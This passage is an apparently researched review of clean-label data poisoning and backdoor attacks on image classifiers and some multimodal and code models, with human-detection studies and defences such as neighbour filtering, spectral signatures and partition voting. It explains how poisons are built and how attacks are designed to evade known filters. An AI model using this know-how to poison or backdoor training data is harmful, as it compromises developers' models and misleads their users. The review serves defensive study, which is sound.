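Geiping and colleagues found a cheaper approach by starting from an attack that needs a false label. If the attacker could put the target, a photograph of an otter, into the training set with the label "Labrador", its gradient would push the network's weights towards that answer. She cannot control labels, but she can alter real pictures of Labradors so that together they push the weights in nearly the same direction:

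∇L(otter, "Labrador") ≈ average of ∇L(altered Labradors, "Labrador")

Training on a correctly labelled image of a Labrador raises the probability that the network assigns to "Labrador" for that image. The attacker wants the network to assign a higher probability to "Labrador" for an image of an otter too. Altering the Labrador image affects which weights training changes, so the attacker chooses alterations that make training change the weights that matter for the otter.

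The sizes of the gradients vary greatly during training, so the method matches only their directions. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a network with two weights, for example, the mislabelled otter might have the gradient (3, 4) and the altered Labradors the average gradient (4, 3). The similarity is then (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 0.96. A small training step of size η on those Labradors lowers the otter's loss under the wrong label by about 24η, although the otter is not in the data. If ordinary Labradors have the gradient (−4, 3), the similarity is zero, and a step on them barely changes that loss.

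Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough and the directions stay aligned, every step of normal training also advances the attacker's goal. The proof assumes alignment throughout training, but the method aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, taken from an already trained network. Their evidence that this is enough comes from experiments. In a poisoned run they measured, the similarity between the gradients stayed positive until the end, whereas in a clean run it became negative after the early phase.

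Developers often crop, shift and flip training pictures at random so that the network learns to cope with variety, and this can disrupt the match. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded every time without these changes but only 32.5% of the time with them. When the attacker designed the poison to allow for random changes, the success rate rose to 91%.

The group also compared four attacks on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered. Bullseye polytope is a refinement of the polytope attack.

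| Attack | Success on a six-layer network, ε = 32 | Success on an 18-layer network, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

The feature-space methods do fairly well on the shallow network but almost always fail on the deeper one. The percentages are rough because each comes from ten targets. The group also rebuilt the bullseye and feature-collision attacks in its own framework. *MetaPoison* itself reports 72% on a similar 20-layer network, so results can differ a lot between laboratories even before anyone retests the attacks under standard conditions.

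Gradient matching is fast enough to use on ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues report that altering 0.1% of the pictures, with ε = 8, compromised a 34-layer network trained from scratch. On an 18-layer network, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the pictures altered.

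These percentages make the attack look easier than it is. The method alters only pictures from the class that the attacker wants the target mistaken for, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of broadly similar size. *MetaPoison* points out that one class among 1,000 equal ones makes up only 0.1% of the data. Altering 0.1% of ImageNet therefore meant controlling nearly every Labrador picture in it, and altering 0.05% meant controlling about half. An outsider who posts a few pictures online has far less control. *MetaPoison* tried spreading the poison across all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but this took 10% of the data and succeeded only 40–50% of the time.

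### Backdoors with correct labels

Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures is a poor way to plant a backdoor. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of a quarter of the training pictures in one CIFAR-10 class. When they repeated this for each of the ten classes, the trigger worked more than half the time for only one. A network is unlikely to learn the pattern when it can already recognise a bird by its wings and beak.

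When Turner and colleagues first made the pictures harder to recognise, 75 poisoned pictures (0.15% of the training set) were enough for the trigger to work more than half the time for half of the classes. The trained network misclassified the poisoned pictures when they removed the pattern, which is good evidence that it relied on the pattern. Adding a little random noise to the pictures also helped the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Their explanation is that the network must learn to follow the pattern even when other features are present, as they will be in the pictures the attacker later wants misclassified.

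In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash used feature collision to place ordinary-looking pictures of one class near patched pictures of another, so the patch never appeared in the training data. The developer then retrained a network to tell the two classes apart, using 800 clean pictures of the poisoned class and 100 poisoned ones. The network was 98% accurate without the patch, but its accuracy fell to 40% when a patch covered less than 2% of the picture.

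Unlike the attacks on a single target, the backdoor attack by Saha and colleagues worked on pictures they had not used to design the poison, with the patch in random positions. They achieved this by varying the patched pictures and the patch's position while designing the poison. A backdoor can therefore work better than a single-target attack against a camera that takes a new picture each time, provided that the attacker can get the patch in front of it.

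Like other attacks based on feature collision, the hidden trigger fails when the developer trains from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaced feature collision with gradient matching and updated the attacker's own copy of the network while preparing the poison. Its hidden trigger worked on networks trained from scratch, including networks trained on ImageNet and networks whose design the attacker did not know.

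### Recent work and newer kinds of model

All these methods except the simplest blending depend on fine pixel patterns, which a developer can try to remove before training. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each training picture from a limited set of learned pieces, which filters out small alterations. In its own tests, poisoning then succeeded at most 1.64% of the time, and the networks were still 91–95% accurate on clean pictures. An attacker who expects such a filter might design alterations to survive it, as Geiping and colleagues did with random cropping.

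Attacks that use correctly labelled examples have also spread from picture classifiers to models that combine images and text. Nightshade alters pictures of dogs so that their internal features resemble those of cats, which is in effect a feature-collision attack on an image generator. *CBV* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor for models that take a picture and produce text. The attacker publishes a poisoned data set in a public repository and knows nothing about the design or training of the model that someone later builds with it. The trigger is meant to make that model produce text the attacker has chosen.

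*HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in such models, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier than those that use false labels. This is a general remark, not a test result, though it fits Turner and colleagues' experience that correct labels alone were not enough.

The formulas also apply to vision transformers, the main alternative to the convolutional networks in the image-classification experiments above. A transformer also computes features and learns by following gradients, so an attacker can look for collisions or match gradients in the same way. The success rates are less likely to carry over. In *MetaPoison*'s tests, pictures designed on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20 than pictures designed on ResNet20 did on VGG13. Both are convolutional networks, and a transformer differs from either one more than they differ from each other.

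## Whether human reviewers can spot poisoned examples

A person who reviews training data can check whether each label is right and whether anyone has altered the example. Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labeled examples by definition, so checking the labels won't reveal it. A reviewer may or may not notice the alterations, depending on the attack and the reviewer, and only tests with people can show which. The University of Maryland claims in its summary of *Poison Frogs* that a poisoned image "won't look suspicious, even to a trained observer".

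In ordinary labelling work, annotators only choose a class for each picture. An annotator who sees a slightly grainy frog will label it "frog" and go on to the next picture. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) describes a test of this kind. Annotators sorted 500 natural CIFAR-10 pictures and 500 computer-generated ones, designed as base examples for two poisoning attacks, into ten classes, and did not have to look for signs of tampering. They chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the natural ones.

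### Visible alterations and the limit on pixel changes

Shafahi and colleagues judged by eye how visible their overlays were. At 30% opacity, each pixel combined 30% of the target image's brightness with 70% of the base image's. When they blended an airplane into a small picture of a frog this way, the airplane was often hard to recognise, and they thought an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still call the picture a frog. At 50% the airplane was noticeable. Birds blended into dogs looked less disturbed than airplanes blended into frogs, so the opacity an attacker can use without being noticed varies between pairs of classes.

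Shafahi and colleagues added that an auditor who did not know the target and did not see all the poisoned images side by side would probably not flag them. Fifty dogs with the same faint bird in them might well reveal the attack if seen together. The researchers were giving their impressions of their own pictures and did not measure what reviewers noticed. They also pointed out that an alteration can be visible without being suspicious. A reviewer would have no reason to object to a clearly visible airplane in the sky behind a frog, because many photographs contain more than one object.

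Besides the cat that one attack made unrecognisable, Schwarzschild and colleagues show an airplane that the polytope attack covered in heavy noise. They blame the loose limits that researchers had set on changes to each pixel. The polytope attack allowed changes of up to 25.5 of 255 brightness levels and the hidden-trigger backdoor up to 16, while feature collision penalised large changes but set no fixed limit. To compare the attacks fairly, they limited all of them to 8 levels (ε = 8), a value borrowed from research on evasion. Every attack then became less effective, so some of the published success had depended on changes that a careful reviewer might have seen. A 30% overlay easily exceeds this limit. If a pixel's brightness is 100 in the base and 200 in the target, blending raises it to 130, a change of 30 levels.

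A limit on how much each pixel can change does not directly measure whether a person would notice the change. Under a limit of 8 levels, an attacker could change one pixel or every pixel by 8 levels, though a viewer is far more likely to notice the second. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, doubts that simple distance measures can guarantee that a poisoned picture still resembles the original, and thinks an attacker would have to inspect the overlays by hand.

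*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 numerical measures of image change with what people noticed. For attacks that spread faint noise across a picture, the largest pixel change had a rank correlation of only about 0.05 with detection when people could not see the original, while the average change had a correlation between 0.7 and 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attacks ranked in the same order on both the measure and detection. The largest change predicted so little partly because many of these attacks limited it to the same value, 8. But *WaNet* (2021), a backdoor that bends a picture slightly instead of adding noise, changed some pixels about four times as much as those attacks did, and people rarely noticed it.

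Liu and colleagues concluded that a limit of 8 is too high to keep noise from being noticed, especially on a plain background such as a blue sky or a white wall. An attack that stays within the limit Schwarzschild and colleagues chose can therefore be compared with other attacks but may still be visible.

### Studies in which people looked for altered images

Few controlled studies have tested whether people can spot poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues observed in 2022 that researchers often called their attacks stealthy but rarely measured this. Liu's team recreated 10 published evasion attacks and 10 published backdoor attacks on six image datasets. Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs of images.

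| What the students saw | Altered images they detected | Unaltered images they wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Each image alone, after three unaltered examples from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Each image alone, with no examples | 67.9% | 23.7% |

The side-by-side result is the least useful for judging whether reviewers can spot poisoned pictures, because a developer who collects pictures from strangers does not have the originals, and one who does could compare the files with software. Students noticed a colour filter 98.6% of the time when they could see the original beside the filtered picture, but at most 39% of the time when they could not.

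Liu and colleagues call clean-label poisons "highly detectable", whether or not reviewers have unaltered examples for reference. They also found that people noticed noise-based backdoors 70% to 80% of the time, but noise-based evasion attacks only about 50% to 60% of the time. They attribute the difference to backdoors needing stronger noise, because the network has to learn a new feature. Few studies compare the two kinds of attack using the same reviewers, and this one counts against the claim that poisoning is harder to detect. It is weak evidence about clean-label poisoning, because only two of the 20 attacks kept correct labels, and only one of those was noise-based.

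*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) recruited 48 professional labellers from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with their labels, including 100 poisoned examples. The labellers had to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label. They caught about 92% of the images with only a false label, but fewer than 14% of the clean-label poisons, which have a correct label and an altered picture. Across all the attacks, they also flagged 9% of the clean images. Flagging 9% of all images at random would catch 9% of the poisoned ones, so the labellers did only slightly better than chance on clean-label poisons.

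The two groups had different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. The students judged 20 images and knew they were looking for odd ones; in the side-by-side version, nine out of ten pictures were altered. The labellers judged 1,000 images and also had to consider the labels, which is closer to a real audit. But the choice of attacks may have made the labellers look worse. Three of the five clean-label attacks were versions of Narcissus, a backdoor that Zeng, Pan and several of their co-authors had designed. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of higher resolution to future work.

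Newer attacks have produced results even closer to guessing. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on developers who enlarge a small data set with computer-generated pictures. The attacker hides the trigger in the generator's internal representation of each picture, before it becomes pixels. The researchers told twenty people what triggers typically look like and asked them to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. The poison still worked, with success rates from 40% on a collection of car photographs to 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10. The attack is demanding, though, because the attacker must interfere with the generator and the experiments used a poison rate of 20%.

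Other studies suggest that some attacks are much harder to spot than others. In a test of *Megatron* (2024), a backdoor for vision transformers, volunteers tried to identify poisoned images shown beside clean ones. For about half of the images, they succeeded less than 48% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Some of the other half may have been easy to spot. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that its new attack fooled people 49.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for an older one. In the *WaNet* study, 40 people trained to recognise the method looked at traffic signs, half of them altered, and misjudged 38.6% of the altered ones.

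Most of these tests were run by people presenting a new attack, who have an interest in showing that reviewers miss it. All of them tested backdoors or evasion, so reviewers never had to look for pictures made to change a network's answer on a single target, which is the kind of attack the claim about trained observers was originally about.

The choice of reviewers matters too, and a developer who buys cheap human review may get very little from it. Liu and colleagues first tried to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The answers to 200 questionnaires were almost random. Workers called about half of the pairs different, whether the two pictures were identical or completely different.

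### What an audit of a large data set would find

Even a capable reviewer can only find the poisoned examples she looks at. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000,000 images in a data set are poisoned and she examines 10,000 at random. Each poisoned image has a 1% chance of being in her sample, so the chance that she sees at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose also that she recognises each poisoned image she sees with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that she both sees and recognises a particular one is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the chance that the audit finds any of them is

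1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The table also gives the results for a recognition rate of 14%, about the most that the professional labellers managed on clean-label poisons.

| Images examined | Recognition rate | Chance of finding at least one of 100 poisoned images | Chance of finding a single poisoned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 at random | 14% | 13% | 0.14% |
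| All 1,000,000 | 5% | Over 99% | 5% |
| All 1,000,000 | 14% | Over 99% | 14% |

Examining every image takes less time than one might expect. When given unaltered examples for reference, the median student in Liu and colleagues' study took 66 seconds to check 20 images. At that speed, one person working full time would need about 920 hours, or 23 weeks, to check a million images.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If reviewers performed like the professional labellers, they would flag about 91,000 clean images along with at most 14 poisoned ones. The developer could discard all the flagged images, but would lose 9% of the data and still train on at least 86 poisoned images. Reviewing the flagged images again would help only if the second reviewer could see something the first could not.

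Assuming that detections are independent also makes the audit look more effective than it is. One attacker's images usually share a method, so a reviewer who misses the pattern in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, 5% of reviewers recognise every poisoned image and the rest recognise none. A single reviewer then has a 5% chance of finding anything, even if she examines the whole data set. With 20 reviewers, the chance that at least one recognises the images rises to about 64%, but adding reviewers does not help if nobody can see the alteration.

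A reviewer who checks a random sample will also seldom see poisoned images side by side, since the sample of 10,000 contains only one on average. Shafahi and colleagues thought that seeing them together might expose an attack. She would have a better chance if she sorted the images by contributor or class, because the poisoned images may all come from one account or carry one label. Sorting doesn't help against an attack that needs only one image, like the one on the dog-and-fish network.

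### X-rays, heart traces, records and text

Checking the label on a medical image may require expert knowledge. Most people can tell a frog from an airplane, but only a trained reader can say whether a chest X-ray shows early pneumonia, and trained readers sometimes disagree. A radiologist checking for disease may also ignore faint grain, because ordinary scans contain some. But Liu and colleagues found noise easiest to see on plain backgrounds, and X-rays have large smooth areas. Radiologists also often increase the contrast, which could make an alteration stand out. Results from photographs of frogs cannot show which effect is stronger.

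A heart trace is a graph of voltage over time. A small added ripple could pass for interference from a patient's movements, and a smooth change to the shape of a beat might look like normal variation between people. The reviewer would be judging whether the trace is plausible for some patient, which is a much looser test than whether it matches what the machine recorded.

A reviewer checking a table of records can object only to impossible values or unlikely combinations, since a blood pressure of 141 looks as normal as one of 138. *CAT* (2024) includes a small test on similar data, lists of attributes that a model uses to classify birds. Three computer vision experts tried to separate 30 poisoned lists from 30 clean ones. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned lists they found with the share of their accusations that were right, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling all 60 lists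 poisoned would have scored 0.667, almost as high as the best expert. Three people are too few to establish a detection rate, but the test gives no reason to expect that experts can spot poisoned records by reading them.

Reviewers of text tend to look for odd wording, but a fluent sentence can still be poisoned. In medical writing, it can also be false in a way that only a specialist would recognise. In a pilot test for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two of six doctoral students found the one poisoned sentence among 100, although the researchers considered the test too small to support any conclusion. Code takes longer to review. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), people with computer science degrees spent an average of 126 minutes on a set of code samples and could not tell the poisoned samples from the normal ones.

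## What testing and automated screening can find

Besides human review, developers can use accuracy tests and software that filters the training data. A targeted attack changes test accuracy by less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained networks on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for each attack they studied. Their accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points, or six to nine of the 10,000 test pictures, so one changed answer would not stand out. The networks also got more than 500 test pictures wrong for ordinary reasons.

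The target probably isn't among the test pictures. If a fault affects one real input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including an affected input.

Backdoored networks pass ordinary tests because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) compared a clean network, which scored 92.7%, with backdoored networks that scored between 92.2% and 93.3%. A developer who chose the network with the highest score would have picked a backdoored one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) warns of the same problem in models that process computer code. Its backdoors worked every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

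Accuracy tests reveal attacks that damage a model's performance broadly, as long as the test data are clean. To find other attacks, developers need to examine the training examples.

### Comparing labels with those of neighbours

Feature collision creates a mismatch that software can look for. The poisoned picture is labelled "frog", but the network places it among airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a filter around this mismatch in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. The filter computes the features of every training picture and finds each picture's k nearest neighbours in feature space. It removes any picture whose label isn't the most common one among those neighbours, and the developer trains on the rest.

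The number of neighbours, k, has to be large enough that the poisoned pictures can't outnumber the clean ones. Suppose 50 poisoned frogs surround one airplane. Among the 101 nearest neighbours of any poisoned frog, at most 49 are other poisoned frogs, so at least 52 are something else, and nearly all of those will be airplanes. A developer doesn't know how many poisoned pictures there are, but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of examples in a class, because a much larger k removes too many clean pictures.

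In tests on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned pictures from 16 feature-collision attacks, along with 0.6% of the clean pictures. It also removed all 510 poisoned pictures from 102 convex polytope attacks, along with 4.3% of the clean pictures. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A simpler filter that removed the pictures farthest from the average of their class did almost as well against the polytope attacks, but found only 395 of the 800 feature-collision pictures.

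These results depend on three assumptions:

- The developer already has a network trained on clean data to compute the features. In both tests, the poisoned pictures arrived only when the developer retrained that network.
- The poisoned pictures lie among those of the target's class.
- The target's class has enough examples to outvote the poison. The filter became less reliable when this class was less than 70% as large as the others, although copying its examples until the classes were equal solved the problem.

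The second assumption often fails for newer attacks. When Han and colleagues tested the same filter against attacks with 500 poisoned pictures, it found between 19 and 219 of them on average. Bullseye polytope places the target near the centre of the poisoned pictures, but each picture can still be some distance from the target. Gradient matching doesn't aim for any particular place in feature space. The choice of attacks in the original test may also have helped the filter, because Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisoned pictures that had fooled an undefended network.

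### Looking for an unusual direction

Tran and colleagues' filter, called spectral signatures, doesn't need a clean network. It looks within each class for a small group of examples that all differ from the rest in the same way:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the features of every example in a class.
2. Subtract the class average from each list of features.
3. Find the direction in feature space along which the lists vary most.
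4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain from random starting values.

For example, suppose a class has 95 clean examples, whose features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5 poisoned ones that all lie 12 units from the clean average on the same side. The poisoned examples move the class average by 0.6 units and raise the variance in their direction to about 7.8, so the filter picks that direction. Each poisoned example then scores about (12 − 0.6)² = 130, while even a clean example three units out on the opposite side scores about 13.

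If the poisoned examples were just 1 unit away, the variance in their direction would be about 1.05, and the filter might well pick another direction. Even if it picked the right one, a poisoned example would score 0.9, less than many clean examples. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/q, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and q is the poisoned share of the class. The proof therefore requires a larger distance for a smaller attack, about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is.

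The experiments used backdoors with false labels on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% or 10% of a class. The filter left at most 57 of these in the data and often none, and the backdoor almost stopped working after retraining. The filter missed the most pictures in the test with the weakest backdoor. This makes sense because a network that relies heavily on a trigger also separates the pictures that contain it.

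The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned pictures, and the filter removes one and a half times that many from every class. With a guess of 250, it would remove 375 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to find at most 250 poisoned ones.

Saha and colleagues tried the filter on their hidden-trigger backdoor, whose training pictures have correct labels and no visible patch. They specified which class was poisoned and set the filter to flag 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It flagged none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair.

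The filter can still work when poisoned pictures have correct labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how often a network correctly classified pictures that contained the trigger. Filtering raised that rate from 42% to 86% for one clean-label backdoor, but only from 13% to 14% for a backdoor with false labels and the same proportion of poisoned data. Whether the filter works seems to depend more on how the network represents the poisoned pictures than on whether their labels are correct.

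### Cleaning from a few confirmed examples

A filter can do much better if someone has already found a few poisoned pictures. SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues developed, starts with 22 pictures from the suspect data that an expert has examined: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two poisoned ones. It compares every other picture with these 22, using a network trained on a separate collection. Each comparison gives a similarity s of at most 1, and the filter then computes

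poison score = (sum of e^(τs) over the poisoned examples) / (sum of e^(τs) over all 22 examples)

The number τ controls how much more weight the closest examples get. In one set of tests, training produced a τ of about 13. With that value, a picture whose similarity is 0.5 to both poisoned examples and 0.2 to all the clean ones scores 0.83. SAGE removes any picture that scores at least 0.5. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.3, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the picture.

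Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other filters, including Deep k-NN, Meta-Sift and EPIC, in tests where 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures were poisoned. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC drops pictures whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training. The table shows averages over 20 attacks with ε = 16.

| Attack, and its success rate with no filter | Filter | Poisoned pictures found | All pictures removed | Success rate after filtering |
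|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, 100% | SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0% |
| | Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0% |
| | Meta-Sift | 84 | 1,000 | 35% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15% |
| Gradient matching, 95% | SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| | Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| | Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| | EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |

Against gradient matching, EPIC threw away 40% of the data and still missed most of the poisoned pictures, although it looks as good as SAGE if judged only by success rates.

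The gradient-matching success rates should also be read with some caution. The undefended networks were 94.9% accurate on ordinary test pictures, while those trained after Deep k-NN were 90.1% accurate. Deep k-NN had removed less than 0.5% of the data, which shouldn't have lowered accuracy by almost five points. The defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way, which could explain part of the fall in attack success. Such a difference wouldn't affect the counts of poisoned pictures found.

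SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned pictures and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% (six of 20 attacks) to 10% (two of 20). Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Han and colleagues expect that it may also do worse on images unlike everyday photographs, such as medical scans.

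The bigger difficulty is finding the two confirmed examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never misses a poisoned picture would need to examine about 200 random pictures to find two. An expert who recognises 14% of poisoned pictures, about the most that professional labellers managed, would need to examine about 1,400. If only 100 pictures in a million are poisoned, even the expert who never misses one would need to examine about 20,000. SAGE is therefore most useful after an investigation has found part of an attack.

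### Attacks designed to pass a known filter

An attacker can read how a published filter works and design the poison to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that each removed the most unusual 5% of examples in every class. One filter measured each example's distance from the class average, and another measured its distance from neighbouring examples. The filters stopped the older attacks they tried, but their new attacks got past all five. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

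One trick was to put the poisoned examples close together. A filter that looks for isolated examples won't flag them because they are each other's neighbours. This trick wouldn't defeat Deep k-NN by itself, since Deep k-NN compares each example with enough neighbours to include some from outside the cluster. The attacker can also search only for poisoned examples that fall within a filter's limits.

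Another of the five filters removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly. To get past it, the attacker first chooses the bad model she wants the developer to end up with, then looks for examples that lead training towards that model and that the model fits well. An older attack that left out this step raised the spam filter's error rate to only 10% when the developer screened the training data this way.

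The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were all linear classifiers. When the developer used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one she expected, the filter that removes badly fitted examples prevented much of the damage. The attacks could also use wrongly labelled examples, and they raised overall error, which an accuracy test on clean data would reveal. The results are therefore good evidence that a filter's success against old attacks is a poor predictor of its success against new ones, but weaker evidence about clean-label attacks on a single target.

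Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. They point out that such an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, so that two confirmed ones would reveal less about the others. The added variety might weaken the attack, but nobody can tell by how much without testing it.

### When a planted pattern is also a natural one

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter, however good, can detect every backdoor. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures from other classes as cats when a hat was added. The hat worked as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph with a correct label. Without other information about the data, a filter cannot distinguish the hat from an ordinary feature such as whiskers.

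Some triggers exist even when no one has planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make an ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, and researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Anyone could exploit these patterns without altering the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every filter must make an assumption about the clean data or the attack. The spectral signatures method, for instance, assumes that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in feature space. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

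Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. They measure a pattern's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the network's answers on other examples that contain it. They estimated this by training 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one case) and retrained. In all eight experiments, the retrained networks correctly classified at least 83% of pictures with the trigger. Training so many networks is impractical for most developers, but the assumption is sensible because an attacker could exploit any natural pattern stronger than the planted one, so the developer would want to know about that pattern too.

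The argument is about what a filter can infer from the data alone. A developer who knows that cats rarely wear hats, or that all the hats came from one contributor, has more information. The argument is also about patterns shared by many examples. The poisoned pictures in an attack on one target may have no visible pattern in common, and the argument doesn't establish whether a filter could find them.

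### Training that weakens poison without finding it

A developer can also change the training method so that poisoned examples do less harm, without having to identify them. The easiest way is to randomly crop, shift and flip the training images, as many developers already do. However, the gradient matching attack usually still succeeded when the attacker accounted for these changes.

At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to each picture that would most increase the network's error, instead of making a random change. Peri and colleagues found that networks pre-trained this way resisted 98.6% of convex polytope attacks, but were only 85% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 94% for networks trained normally.

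Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, guarantees a limit on how much any single training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. The training program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. Suppose the limit is a factor of 2, and that without poison there is a 1% chance of training a network that misclassifies the target. One poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 2%, and five can raise it to at most 32%. With seven the limit is 128%, so the guarantee no longer offers any protection. A stricter limit covers more poisoned examples but requires more noise, which makes it harder for the network to learn from rare cases. A hospital would have to weigh this tradeoff carefully, because rare diseases are among the things it most needs the network to learn.

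Developers often use regularisation, which penalises large weights, to stop a model from fitting odd examples too closely. But Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation generally made their poisoning attacks more damaging, because the model also fitted the clean examples less well.

### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples can't change a particular prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) achieve this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by dividing the training data into parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For pictures, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts, and uses the remainder. An attacker can therefore choose which part her own picture goes into, but she can't move anyone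 else's.

Suppose 150 of 250 models call a traffic sign "stop" and 70 call it "speed limit". An inserted picture reaches only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 39 such changes, "stop" still wins by 111 to 109. A fortieth makes it 110 each, and the result depends on the rule for ties. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker made the pictures, whether their labels are right or whether anyone could detect them.

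Altering a picture already in the data counts as two changes, because it removes the old picture and inserts a new one, possibly in a different part. The same vote is therefore certain to survive 19 altered pictures, but not necessarily 20.

The method also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained without poisoned data. If it does, the attack is evasion, and protecting the training data won't stop it.

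The guarantees are much smaller for realistic pictures than for simple ones. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted pictures for handwritten digits, 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. Those guarantees would cover an attack that needs only one inserted picture, but the attacks on networks trained from scratch typically used hundreds. An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail, but the proof doesn't rule out its success.

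Dividing the training data reduces accuracy because each model trains on so little of it. If a developer divides CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, each model learns ten classes from only 200 pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as significant, and note that many patterns a network needs appear in only a few examples. Most of the 250 models would have no examples of such a pattern. The developer also has to run all 250 models for every prediction, which could be too slow for a car.

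To tolerate more poisoned examples, a developer must split the data into more parts, and eventually each part is too small to learn from. Better design may not remove this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its share of the data, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

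### Whether poisoning is harder to detect than other problems

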